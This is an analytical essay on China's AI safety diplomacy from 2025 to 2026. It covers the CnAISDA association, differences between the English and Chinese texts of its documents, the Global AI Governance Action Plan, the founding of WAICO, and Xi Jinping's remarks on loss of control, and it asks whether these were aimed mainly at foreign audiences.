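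Fu's argument for open source deserves less trust than the rest of the article. Chinese developers are among the leaders in open-source models, so she would want foreigners to believe the argument whether or not it was true. At the Paris forum, she accused the United States of blocking China's technological progress and poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation, which suggests that she was not trying to please the US government. European officials and scientists, who were worried about risk and uneasy about American policy, were a more likely audience.

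### How much of this was for foreigners

CnAISDA's website had no Chinese version, which suggests it was written for a foreign audience. DigiChina found only a few references to the organisation on Chinese social media. The site described CnAISDA's role as representing China in dialogue and collaboration with research institutions abroad, and the organisation showed no sign of taking on domestic work such as testing models before release. According to Singer and colleagues, it had no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events in Paris, described it as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body and said it was unlikely to matter much without an agenda and resources.

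The social media evidence is weak, because DigiChina searched before the launch. The Institute for AI International Governance reported that several outlets broadcast the launch live to more than 140,000 people online. They included CGTN, a state broadcaster aimed mainly at foreigners, and Weibo and iFeng, which serve Chinese readers. The figure comes from the organisers and doesn't show how many people stayed to watch. Still, sponsors who cared only about foreign opinion would have had little reason to arrange a broadcast on Weibo.

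The network structure is also poor evidence that the association was for show. Canada, France and India had built their AI safety institutes out of existing organisations too, and France and India had announced theirs only a month before. The lack of any money or staff matters more. It meant that the launch took little commitment, so the launch is weak evidence of how seriously the Chinese government took the risks.

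The association's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official English name reverses "development" and "safety", drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues suggest that the reversal may stress safety for foreigners while keeping development first at home. "Association" may have been a way to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Fu Ying kept "network" in her article, so the English name was apparently not settled by the launch.

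Older English versions of the name support the idea that someone changed the order deliberately. DigiChina found another website, first archived in September 2024, with the same Chinese name and the English title "China AI Development and Safety Network". That month Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who later appeared among CnAISDA's experts, showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Both names put "Development" before "Safety", as the Chinese does. It is unknown who ran the earlier website or whether it was connected to the later association, but an obvious literal translation was already in use before the association's website appeared with a different one by February.

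However, the Institute for AI International Governance put "development" first in the English headline of its own report on the launch, and used both orders in the text. If the organisers meant the order as a message to foreigners, they were careless with it. They may simply have wanted initials that looked like "AISI". Either way, the English name made the association look more like its foreign counterparts than the Chinese name did.

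### The launch document in English and Chinese

The document shared at the launch contains six proposals for international cooperation. Singer and colleagues reproduce an excerpt in Chinese and English, though it is unclear which version came first. Much of the content is the same. Both versions give the UN the central place in governance, propose that AI safety institutes share what they learn, and call for scientific agreement on "red lines" (红线). The most alarming language, about AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks (灾难性或生存性风险) to humanity, also appears in both.

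There are several differences in detail.

| Subject | English version | Chinese version, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| What countries want to cooperate on | AI safety and governance | AI development and safety governance (发展和安全治理) |
| Systems that may cause catastrophe | Set early warning thresholds | Give early warning (进行预警) |
| Dangerous models | Curb their proliferation and operation | Have the means to curb their distribution (分发) and operation |
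| False information | Combat manipulation of public opinion and disinformation | Combat the making and spreading of false information |
| International experts | Panels to identify and assess risks | A group to identify risks and to test and evaluate (测试评估) |
| Help for poorer countries | Build AI governance capabilities | Improve AI safety governance capabilities (安全治理能力) |

The most important difference concerns thresholds. Setting a threshold means deciding in advance when a system is dangerous enough to require a response, whereas an early warning could be just a scientist's alert about an existing system. The Seoul Commitments had made thresholds familiar abroad, and foreign readers noticed the word. In October 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that the document "establishes" early warning thresholds, although even the English version only proposes them.

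A translator might have added "thresholds" without any instruction, because "early warning" reads awkwardly as the object of an English verb. The English is stronger, but the Chinese version also mentions red lines in the same sentence, so a Chinese reader would still learn that the document calls for limits.

The missing "development" in the first row matters because, as with the name, a Chinese phrase that starts with "development" became an English phrase that starts with "safety". One such change could easily be accidental, but two are somewhat less likely to be. The English phrase about manipulating public opinion may also have been chosen for foreign readers, since Western governments often discuss AI and elections in those terms, but a translator could just as well have wanted a fuller phrase.

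The last two rows show changes in the opposite direction. The Chinese version proposes international experts who would test AI systems, but the English version omits the testing, the part most likely to interest foreign safety institutes. The English version also drops "safety" from the proposal on poorer countries. The translator rendered *anquan* as "safety" in most of the document but as "security" for the proposed research networks. Anyone editing the text for foreign specialists would probably have corrected these things. Translating "distribution" as "proliferation" also looks like ordinary loose translation, even though the English word sounds more like arms control.

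Hurried translation therefore explains most of the differences better than deliberate tailoring to two audiences does. The thresholds and the missing "development" are exceptions, but they are small compared with what the two versions share.

### The competition to become China's institute

Chinese institutes had been trying to fill this role since the middle of 2024. At BAAI's annual conference that June, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when Tegmark raised the possibility of a Chinese AI safety institute, according to Singer and colleagues. In July, the Third Plenum called for supervision of AI *anquan*, which gave the institutes more reason to expect official support. Rumours followed about what form the institute would take and who would lead it.

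*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes the main contenders. In July 2024, the Shanghai AI Lab's governance centre and a local security testing body opened a Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory with support from municipal departments. In September, an Institute of AI Safety and Governance led by Zeng Yi opened in Beijing and shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI". Zeng had also announced a Chinese AI Safety Network in June. Its homepage was only in English and only linked to its listed members' existing work, which led Elmgren and Guest to doubt its importance within China.

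The idea of such an institute came from Britain and the United States, but the Chinese contenders were competing for recognition from their own government. They had an interest in looking like a foreign AISI because they hoped to become China's equivalent. An English website and abbreviation could help with that even if the intended reader was a Chinese official deciding which organization foreigners would accept as a partner.

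The competition also helps explain why CnAISDA is a coalition, which spared the government from choosing among institutions that all claimed expertise. The new Beijing and Shanghai bodies did not become members in their own right, although Zeng joined through the Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Lab was a founding member. CCID is the hardest member to explain as an attempt to impress foreigners. It had played little part in international debates on AI, and some of its work serves the military industry, which could put foreign partners off. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the "development" part of the association's name, both of which are domestic reasons for including it.

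Singer and colleagues report several signs in late 2024 that an official institute was imminent, but months passed without an announcement. The sponsors could have announced it in Beijing at any time. They waited for the next international summit, in Paris, as one would expect if they wanted the release to reach foreigners, even though the network had grown out of domestic competition.

### The experts' record and the members' tests

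The people who built CnAISDA had publicly voiced concern about advanced AI well before it was founded. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body behind the 2021 ethical norms, which called for human control of AI. Zeng signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In May 2024 Xue and Andrew Yao helped write an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

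Yao had also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023, with Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Zhang's institute, reports five meetings, the latest in London in April 2026. The first took place a month before the Bletchley summit, so the founders cannot have started the dialogues because they wanted a Chinese AISI.

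Many of these statements, including the dialogues and the *Science* article, were also made abroad and in English. But the science ministry issued the 2021 norms in China, and Yao repeated his warnings to an audience in Shanghai. Nobody could have written these older statements to suit the Paris launch, so they are better evidence of what the experts believe than anything they said there.

Some of the member institutions were already testing models. CAICT has evaluated AI since 2018. In early 2024 it put 7,343 questions to eight language models, according to Elmgren and Guest. The questions covered dangerous chemicals and "anti-human tendencies", but also pornography, corporate secrets and public morality. CAICT reported the scores without naming the models. The Shanghai AI Lab had published SALAD-Bench, a set of tests whose topics include help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.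 BAAI's evaluation manual differs more from foreign practice because it has categories for protecting China's national image and for slander against the Communist Party and its leaders.

This work gave CnAISDA expertise to draw on. Some of it resembles what the British and American institutes do, and some serves political control of content. But the members had done all of it under their own names and could continue without an association.

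### Why the government and the experts wanted it

After interviewing dozens of people and surveying hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents, Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably wanted a place in global discussions, while the experts feared catastrophic risks. Professors could speak for China only with official approval, and the government needed representatives whom foreign scientists already knew and believed.

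Their case about the experts rests on the long record of public statements. Their case about the government is more indirect. CnAISDA focuses on international engagement, places no demands on Chinese developers and leaves officials free to regulate later or not at all, at a time when the leadership's priority was economic growth. One would expect this from a government that wanted to be included in international discussions of AI. But nobody has published an internal document that states the motive, and officials may have disagreed.

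Geopolitechs suggests instead that the association's loose structure might reflect a lack of unified leadership among Chinese institutions and a government that had not decided on its approach, or preferred to leave things as they were. If so, the missing staff and budget are a sign of indecision, and the association would have lacked them even without a foreign audience.

China may have wanted a seat in the AISI network for reasons other than prestige. Geopolitechs reports that the Chinese delegation felt the United States had long tried to isolate China from global AI governance, and saw the network as a way to set Western standards for testing models without China. Chinese companies that sell abroad might one day have to meet such standards, so a government could want a say in them for commercial reasons without having a strong view about whether AI might escape human control.

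Singer and colleagues also point out that the government has its own reason to worry, because an accident might happen first in a Chinese laboratory, which would cause the leadership more trouble than a foreign product that most Chinese people cannot use. In April 2025, two months after the launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. The timing is consistent with that reading, but Chinese officials have used similar language about other hazards, and the experts had access to the government before CnAISDA existed. The session is stronger evidence that the leadership took the risks seriously than that CnAISDA had persuaded it.

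### From Shanghai in 2025 to late 2026

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues proposed using WAIC, due the following month, as an early test of CnAISDA's domestic influence. They would look at how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed.

On 26 July CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary there on development and safety, where CAICT and others also released the revised company commitments. Concordia AI called it the association's first major publicised activity since Paris and the first main forum or plenary at WAIC to deal explicitly with AI safety. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about losing control of AI, appeared alongside Yao, Xue and the heads of CAICT and CCID. The plenary made safety more prominent on the programme, but the number of forums on AI safety and governance rose only from 15 the year before to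 16, by Concordia AI's count.

Huo Fupeng, one of the opening speakers, directs an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. He said that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no serving official had publicly confirmed this before. Fu Ying had made the same claim in Paris, but she was a retired diplomat speaking to foreigners. Huo spoke in Shanghai to Chinese officials and companies as well as foreign guests, which would have made it harder for the government to distance itself from the association later.

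His appearance fits Singer and colleagues' guess in June that the planning agency was CnAISDA's sponsor, but doesn't prove it, since Huo referred only to "the government". The result was mixed by the June test. An official had endorsed the association at China's most important AI event, but the commitments released there were voluntary and gave CnAISDA no power over developers.

In October 2025 AI Frontiers reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It had held well-attended panels at WAIC on subjects such as systemic risks from AI agents and technical methods for verifying international agreements, which were probably new to many in the audience. The article described CnAISDA as an engagement platform, not the supervision system some observers had expected after the Third Plenum. The same three people wrote this article and the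 June paper, so it is a later assessment but not an independent one.

The association's website was still online in spring 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with extinction risk, cites the site's "About Us" page as of 1 April. No permanent staff or separate budget seems to have been announced since the launch.

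The association was active again at WAIC that summer. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance, describes a meeting the association organised on 18 July for more than 70 people. Attendees included delegation members from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long-running tasks, and "cognitive erosion". The participants discussed how to evaluate frontier models, how countries might recognise each other's safety standards, and what role AI safety institutes should play.

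The guest list confirms that CnAISDA still worked mainly with foreigners. One co-host, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, belongs to the state publishing group that produces material about China for readers abroad. But a closed meeting on evaluation methods is better suited to exchanging technical knowledge with specialists than to winning over a wide foreign public. If the association had existed only for show in Paris, its sponsors would have had little reason to organise such a meeting 17 months later.

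The institute's account also gives CnAISDA a wider role than the association's first website did. It says the association will continue to advance research on frontier safety evaluation and promote safety standards, while "representing China" in exchanges with institutes elsewhere. However, the technical work presented that evening came from the members. Yao described benchmarks and automated evaluations developed at Tsinghua, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Lab presented a model for rating how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are. CAICT also runs its own tests. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for its first round of the year.

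## The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and its follow-up

Li Qiang, China's premier, opened WAIC on 26 July 2025, the day of CnAISDA's plenary there. He presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan (人工智能全球治理行动计划) and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The plan and the proposal had more official weight than the companies' pledge or CnAISDA's proposals, because Li ranks second in the Chinese leadership and the conference's ten official hosts included the foreign ministry and the planning agency.

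### Thirteen proposals, one of them mainly about safety

The official English text, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), is time-stamped 23:55 on the day of release. Most of its 13 proposals are about spreading AI and its benefits. They cover innovation, industrial uses, data centres, open-source software, data, energy, technical standards, public services, and help for developing countries.

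Only proposal 10 is mainly about safety. It is the longest of the 13, but takes up little more than a tenth of the text. It calls on all parties to assess AI risks, sort AI into categories and tiers, build a system for testing it, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. It also calls for more research into interpretability (the ability to understand why a model produces a given output) and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. One of its six sentences deals with data security and personal information.

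The plan contains a few other safety provisions. Proposal 5 includes technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, and proposal 9 includes regular safety assessments of AI in public services. Proposal 12, on helping developing countries, includes platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments.

These items are more specific than a general promise to keep AI controllable. But the plan sets no thresholds and lists no circumstances in which a developer would have to stop. It also doesn't mention catastrophic risk, biological weapons or red lines. CnAISDA had used much of this vocabulary in Paris five months earlier, in Chinese as well as English. A government that wanted to impress foreign safety specialists could have reused it.

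The conference, not the central government, issued the plan, and Concordia AI pointed out that no public document named a body to carry it out or explained how it would be carried out. The plan's typical verbs are "explore", "promote" and "advocate". It does little to tie China's hands in Fearon's sense, because it is hard to think of anything that would count as China breaking it.

### Did the plan answer the American one?

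On Wednesday 23 July, three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, a 28-page plan for the United States to dominate AI. Many journalists connected it to China's proposal. Cairns, reporting for CNN, wrote that China had made its proposal "just days after" the American plan. Wang made the connection in a headline, *China launches AI governance plan to counter Trump's strategy*. Hendrix (2025), in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, wrote more cautiously that China was communicating a different posture from the American pursuit of dominance.

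The release date, at least, was not a response. WAIC's *2025世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议记者报名通道开启* (2025), a notice of 25 June inviting journalists to register, gave the conference dates as 26 to 28 July. At a news conference the next day, the organisers said that more than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions had confirmed their attendance, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *World AI Conference 2025 to be held on 70,000 sq m* (2025). The organisers must therefore have settled the dates some time before.

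A domestic deadline explains the timing of the American plan. Trump's Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025 gave his advisers 180 days to submit an action plan. That period ended on 22 July, and the White House published the plan the next day. The two releases would have fallen close together even if neither government had paid attention to the other.

The organisers had also planned for a governance document of some kind, or at least for an occasion suited to one. Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025) shows that by 10 July the programme included a high-level meeting on global AI governance. The foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, Sun Xiaobo, helped answer reporters' questions that day. According to AI在线's *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology will release* (2025), the organisers used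 the same briefing to announce another conference document, an initiative on open-source cooperation. No similar advance notice of the Action Plan seems to be public. But WAIC produced a Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance in 2024 and another action plan in 2026, so a document of this kind is normal for the event.

The wording could still have changed at the last minute, since three days is enough time to rewrite a paragraph or a speech, and no earlier draft is public. The most likely candidate for such a change is a phrase in proposal 2 about reducing and removing "technology barriers", which a reader in July 2025 would connect with American export controls. However, Chinese diplomats had made the same complaint since at least 2023. Even the title has a domestic precedent in the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan that China published in 2024.

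The drafters may also have planned the contrast in advance. The American deadline had been public since January, and observers of the Trump administration would not have expected a plan centred on international cooperation. Chinese officials could therefore have written a more cooperative text in the spring, knowing roughly what the American plan would contain. The timing does not rule this out, but there is no direct evidence for it.

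If Chinese officials wanted to present their plan as a rebuttal to the American one, they missed a good opportunity. On 24 July a reporter from AFP, the French news agency, asked the foreign ministry about the American plan. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that countries should put less emphasis on confrontation and more on sharing the benefits of AI. He did not mention that China would publish its own plan two days later (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025*, 2025).

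The organisers also had domestic reasons to make the conference impressive. When Xi visited Shanghai in April 2025, he told the city to lead in AI development and governance. At the July briefing, city officials described hosting WAIC to a high standard as a way of carrying out his instructions. Releasing a global governance plan in their city would help show that they had followed them, even if the plan made little impression abroad.

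### The Initiative of 2023 and the Belt and Road Forum

Much of the plan's content has an older Chinese source, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Guo described the conference as a step in carrying out the Initiative, and a few days later Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called the Initiative a blueprint for governing AI worldwide.

The Initiative had already proposed testing AI according to its level of risk, managing it by tier and category, making it more explainable and traceable, and keeping it under human control. All of these except human control reappear in proposal 10, and the plan's opening includes "controllability". The Initiative also contains the political themes of 2025: opposition to exclusive groups and technological monopolies, a larger voice for developing countries, and discussion at the UN of a new international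 institution for AI.

The 2025 plan adds the sharing of threat information, emergency response, and mutual recognition of safety assessments. Emergency response was on the Politburo's list in April 2025. Mutual recognition may have come partly from the foreign AI safety institutes, which were already trying to test models together. But it's also a standard idea in trade policy, and a country that exports AI would have thought of it anyway.

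In one clear case, the plan borrows its wording from the UN. Its opening includes the aim of an "inclusive, open, sustainable, fair, safe, and secure" digital future, which is the stated goal of the Global Digital Compact that UN members adopted in September 2024. The plan adds "and intelligent" after "digital" and cites the Compact in the same sentence. Using the Compact's language was a good way to address developing countries, whose governments had helped to negotiate it.

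Xi had announced the 2023 Initiative in Beijing at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting about China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. The forum marked the programme's tenth anniversary, which explains the Initiative's date much as the conference calendar explains the Action Plan's. China may also have wanted its own position on record before Britain hosted the Bletchley summit two weeks later, but the date alone doesn't show that.

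The setting suggests a different audience from Bletchley's. Most of the leaders at the forum came from developing countries, and Western leaders largely stayed away. That made it a good place for Xi to tell governments without advanced AI industries that they had an equal right to the technology, but an odd choice if he mainly wanted to reassure the British and American officials who were worried about dangerous models. The foreign ministry also published the text in English, so officials preparing for Bletchley could read it, but they seem to have been the secondary audience.

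### English, Chinese and "AI Plus"

The Chinese version of the Action Plan appeared on the same day as the English. The state newspaper Global Times published it in full on its Chinese-language site, Huanqiu. The opening and the first proposals match the English almost clause by clause. The one noticeable difference in these passages is that AI "can also be" (也可以是) an international public good in the Chinese version, while in the English it is one. The English wording is slightly more favorable to countries that want access to AI, but a translator could easily have dropped "can" for style. This difference is less significant than the one in CnAISDA's Paris document, where "thresholds" appeared only in the English version.

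Press coverage is harder to judge because nobody seems to have published a count of how English-language and Chinese-language state media covered the plan. There is therefore no good evidence that they stressed safety to one audience and growth to the other. Individual articles can mislead. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), an English page credited to the website of the state broadcaster CCTV, summarises the plan without its provisions on testing, emergencies or tracing. Taken alone, it would suggest that China was hiding the safety content from foreigners. CCTV's Chinese report of Guo's briefing, which Huanqiu also carried, leaves out his exchange with AFP. The English version includes the exchange, but it is a full transcript rather than a news report.

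Official texts allow a somewhat better comparison. The Action Plan calls for more uses of "AI Plus", a domestic slogan that Li introduced in 2024 for applying AI throughout the economy. On 26 August 2025, a month after WAIC, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its main policy under that name. The policy set adoption targets for new smart devices and AI agents of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and assigned the planning agency to coordinate the work.

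The AI Plus policy covers six areas of application and eight kinds of support. One of these 14 parts is mainly about AI safety, as is one of the Action Plan's 13 parts. This is a crude comparison, because the parts differ in length and others mention safety in passing. Still, if the government had been emphasizing safety to foreigners while ignoring it at home, the gap would probably be larger.

The two texts cover somewhat different risks. In the domestic policy, the State Council names opaque models, false outputs and algorithmic discrimination. It also calls for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, which the Politburo had discussed in April. Neither text contains much about catastrophic risks.

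A more important difference is that the AI Plus policy gives Chinese officials targets, dates and a coordinating agency, so their superiors can check what they have done, while the Action Plan gives them none of these. The Chinese government evidently knows how to write a plan for its own officials to carry out, and the Action Plan isn't written that way. This fits a diplomatic document, since few governments attach domestic targets to proposals addressed to the whole world. But the lack of targets and dates makes the later steps a better guide to China's priorities than the plan itself.

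### From a proposal to a treaty organisation

At first, the proposal for an international organisation was even vaguer than the plan. Official media announced that the organisation would "tentatively" have its headquarters in Shanghai and would promote innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance, but gave no timetable. At a meeting of ministers during the conference, Ma invited other countries to help design it. Concordia AI found too few details to judge what the organisation might become.

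A year later, on 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The state news agency Xinhua's report *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai that will uphold the UN Charter. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and governance, and to make sure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". This mandate is broad enough to include safety testing but does not require it.

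The signing was the first time any country had formally announced that it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The lifestyle site Supercar Blondie gives the full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, and its regional totals match other press reports.

| Region | Founding signatories, July 2026 |
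|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |

Of the 29 signatories, only Kenya was also among the ten founding members of the AISI network. No G7 country signed, and neither did India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which all have large AI ambitions. WAICO included almost none of the governments that run safety institutes, so its membership doesn't fit well with an aim of reassuring them. The membership makes much more sense if the organisation is mainly for countries that want computing power, training and some influence over the rules.

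Membership has apparently grown since. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a post on an independent journalist's page about a foreign ministry briefing of November 2026, reports that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress had ratified the agreement and that 38 countries were now founding members. Guo said China was taking the lead in ratifying and that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building in developing countries. The post is a weak source for a treaty ratification, though it identifies the legislative session and the newspaper whose reporter asked the question.

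No budget for WAICO appears to be public, nor any rule on how members will share the costs, so it's difficult to say how large an organisation China has in mind.

Outside specialists disagree about WAICO's purpose. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short comments on the 2026 conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She adds that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations have not been especially successful, and that she won't be convinced until a broader range of countries joins. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) set out two interpretations. The first is that China is building a parallel institution to set standards before the UN can agree on anything binding. The second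 is that WAICO's programme of training, data and computing is so similar to a fund proposed by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, that the two could be joined. They think the first interpretation is right about China's intent and the second about WAICO's actual work.

Guterres attended the signing. The next day, at WAIC, he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His remark, as reported by a state agency, supports the view that the idea grew out of Chinese diplomacy. The Initiative had already raised the possibility of a new institution, and no Western or Japanese-led body was an obvious model for an AI organisation of this sort. The remark doesn't settle whether the organisation will compete with the UN.

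The Action Plan had a less visible follow-up. In July 2026 Sun Xiaobo said that China had "advanced the implementation" of the plan. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), gives no example of a safety measure and moves directly to helping developing countries. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the plan's drafters had asked for, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. But UN members had agreed to set up the Dialogue before China published the plan, so it would probably have met without the plan.

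At the conference on 17 July, the planning agency and other departments released an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan with eight initiatives, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). Unlike the 2025 plan, this one has a named government body behind it, so people can ask the planning agency what it has done. One initiative is about cooperation on safety governance. The others deal with data, computing, open source, applications, training, standards and AI for the common good. The title also replaced "governance" with "cooperation and development".

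Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) introduces this plan to English readers as a way to bridge the "global intelligence divide". The agency also released a third annual collection of cases, titled "AI from China Benefits the World", which Xinhua describes as partly meant to tell stories about China's cooperation abroad. This is plainly signalling to foreign audiences, and it concerns the usefulness of Chinese AI more than its safety.

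### Xi's speech and "loss of control"

Xi first attended WAIC in person in 2026. His keynote on 17 July came the day after the WAICO signing, and the conference drew representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). In *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, Vaid (2026) described Xi's appearance as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance.

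The speech uses stronger language on safety than the 2025 plan. In the official English version, *Full text*, Xi (2026) calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to make sure that AI is "always under human control". Near the end he asks for measures to "forestall loss of control" to be constantly improved. He doesn't explain what loss of control would look like or what the measures are.

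Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control (失控) as a risk of AI in particular. "Controllable" has been common in Chinese AI policy for years and can mean political control, cybersecurity or freedom from foreign technology. "Loss of control" is harder to read in those ways, and Arcesati takes it to mean AI systems that misbehave. She also noticed that Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones (内生和衍生风险), which could mean he was thinking of flaws in the models as well as what people do with them. But she doubts that China's leaders share the concerns of the international AI safety community. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay in which human control included preserving people's own judgment and power in an age of AI.

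The phrase's history suggests that it wasn't meant for foreigners, or at least not only for them. Xi had already warned of loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, in a discussion of future technologies in general. His list of monitoring, warning and emergency response went back to the Politburo's AI session of April 2025, 15 months before he addressed foreign guests in Shanghai. Chinese officials had seen this language several times by then, so it was probably not chosen mainly to please safety researchers abroad.

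The official translation doesn't look tailored to those researchers either. When Xi asks how people can ensure *anquan* once algorithms take part in decisions, the official English has "security". *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, has "safety" in the same place. The official version uses both words elsewhere, so its translators weren't avoiding "safety", but they didn't use it wherever they could.

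Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, interprets the speech partly as a response to foreign opinion. She notes in a comment for DigiChina that safety used to come at the bottom of Chinese leaders' remarks on AI, and that Xi had now given it a prominent place twice within a few days, first at a national science conference. She connects the change with the progress of Chinese models, since the dangers of the most advanced systems seemed distant while those models lagged. Now that they are close to the frontier, she suggests, China has more reason to show people abroad that it shares their worries, especially in markets where it wants customers. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and whether any action will follow.

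In her explanation, better models increase both the incentive to look responsible and the actual danger. Either cause would make Xi talk more about safety at about the same time, so the timing doesn't distinguish them. The science conference is slight evidence for the actual danger being a cause, because its audience was Chinese.

People at WAIC reacted very differently to Xi's speech. A leading AI safety researcher joked to a member of Graylin's group that he could have written Xi's safety remarks himself. People close to the Chinese regulators told the group that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Regulators paid rather little attention to biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities, though some safety institutions were taking more interest. Graylin expects proposals for cooperation on loss of control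 to make little progress and proposals about criminals and terrorists to do better.

These reports don't rule out that Xi's speech was sincere. The group spoke to its contacts around the time of the speech, and regulators could not have changed their priorities in a few days. If China still tests and approves new models the same way a year later, the speech will seem less important than it did in July. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

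### Access has numbers and safety does not

Xi made several promises in Shanghai. Setting the access promises beside the safety ones shows a consistent difference.

| Subject | What Xi promised or urged | Quantity | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Places for people from developing countries | 5,000 | Five years |
| Applications | Cooperation centres with regional groups and BRICS | Six partner groups | Five years |
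| Weather warnings | Use of MAZU, a Chinese AI system | 30 countries | Five years |
| Monitoring and emergencies | Laws, early warning and response systems | None | None |
| Loss of control | Constant refinement of preventive measures | None | None |

Anyone will be able to count the training places in 2031. Chinese officials introduced MAZU at WAIC in 2025 and now have a target number of countries for it to reach. Xi gave his audience no comparable way to check progress on safety, so a foreign government that wanted to know whether China had done more to prevent loss of control by 2031 would have to decide for itself what to look for.

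The access promises are not very expensive. Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year, or fewer than eight per country if shared equally among some 130 developing countries. Still, breaking the promises would annoy governments whose support China wants, so the promises constrain China a little.

WAICO involves much more commitment than the unstaffed network that CnAISDA presented in Paris. China has signed a treaty, brought in other governments and agreed to host the organisation. If the November report is right, it has also ratified the treaty. In Quek's terms, the diplomatic work is a sunk cost and running the headquarters would be an installment cost. Xi has called the organisation a milestone in the history of AI, so it would embarrass him if it turned out to be an empty office.

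By Spence's reasoning, an outsider cannot use WAICO's creation to distinguish a Chinese government that fears losing control of AI from one that only wants influence and export markets. Creating it would take about the same resources from either government, and the second might well value it more. Its creation is therefore fairly good evidence that China is serious about a leading role among developing countries, but almost no evidence of how seriously China takes dangerous models.

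Xi's words on loss of control may be slightly better evidence that he takes the risk seriously, although they are only words. Chinese officials study what he says and cite it to one another, so a regulator who wants to delay a risky model, or a scientist who wants money for safety research, can now quote him. A leader who thought the risk was nonsense would have a reason not to give them that help. That reason is weak, though, because Xi also asked for faster development, and his subordinates can quote that instead. His January remarks to the Politburo had the same effect, and no foreigners were in the room.

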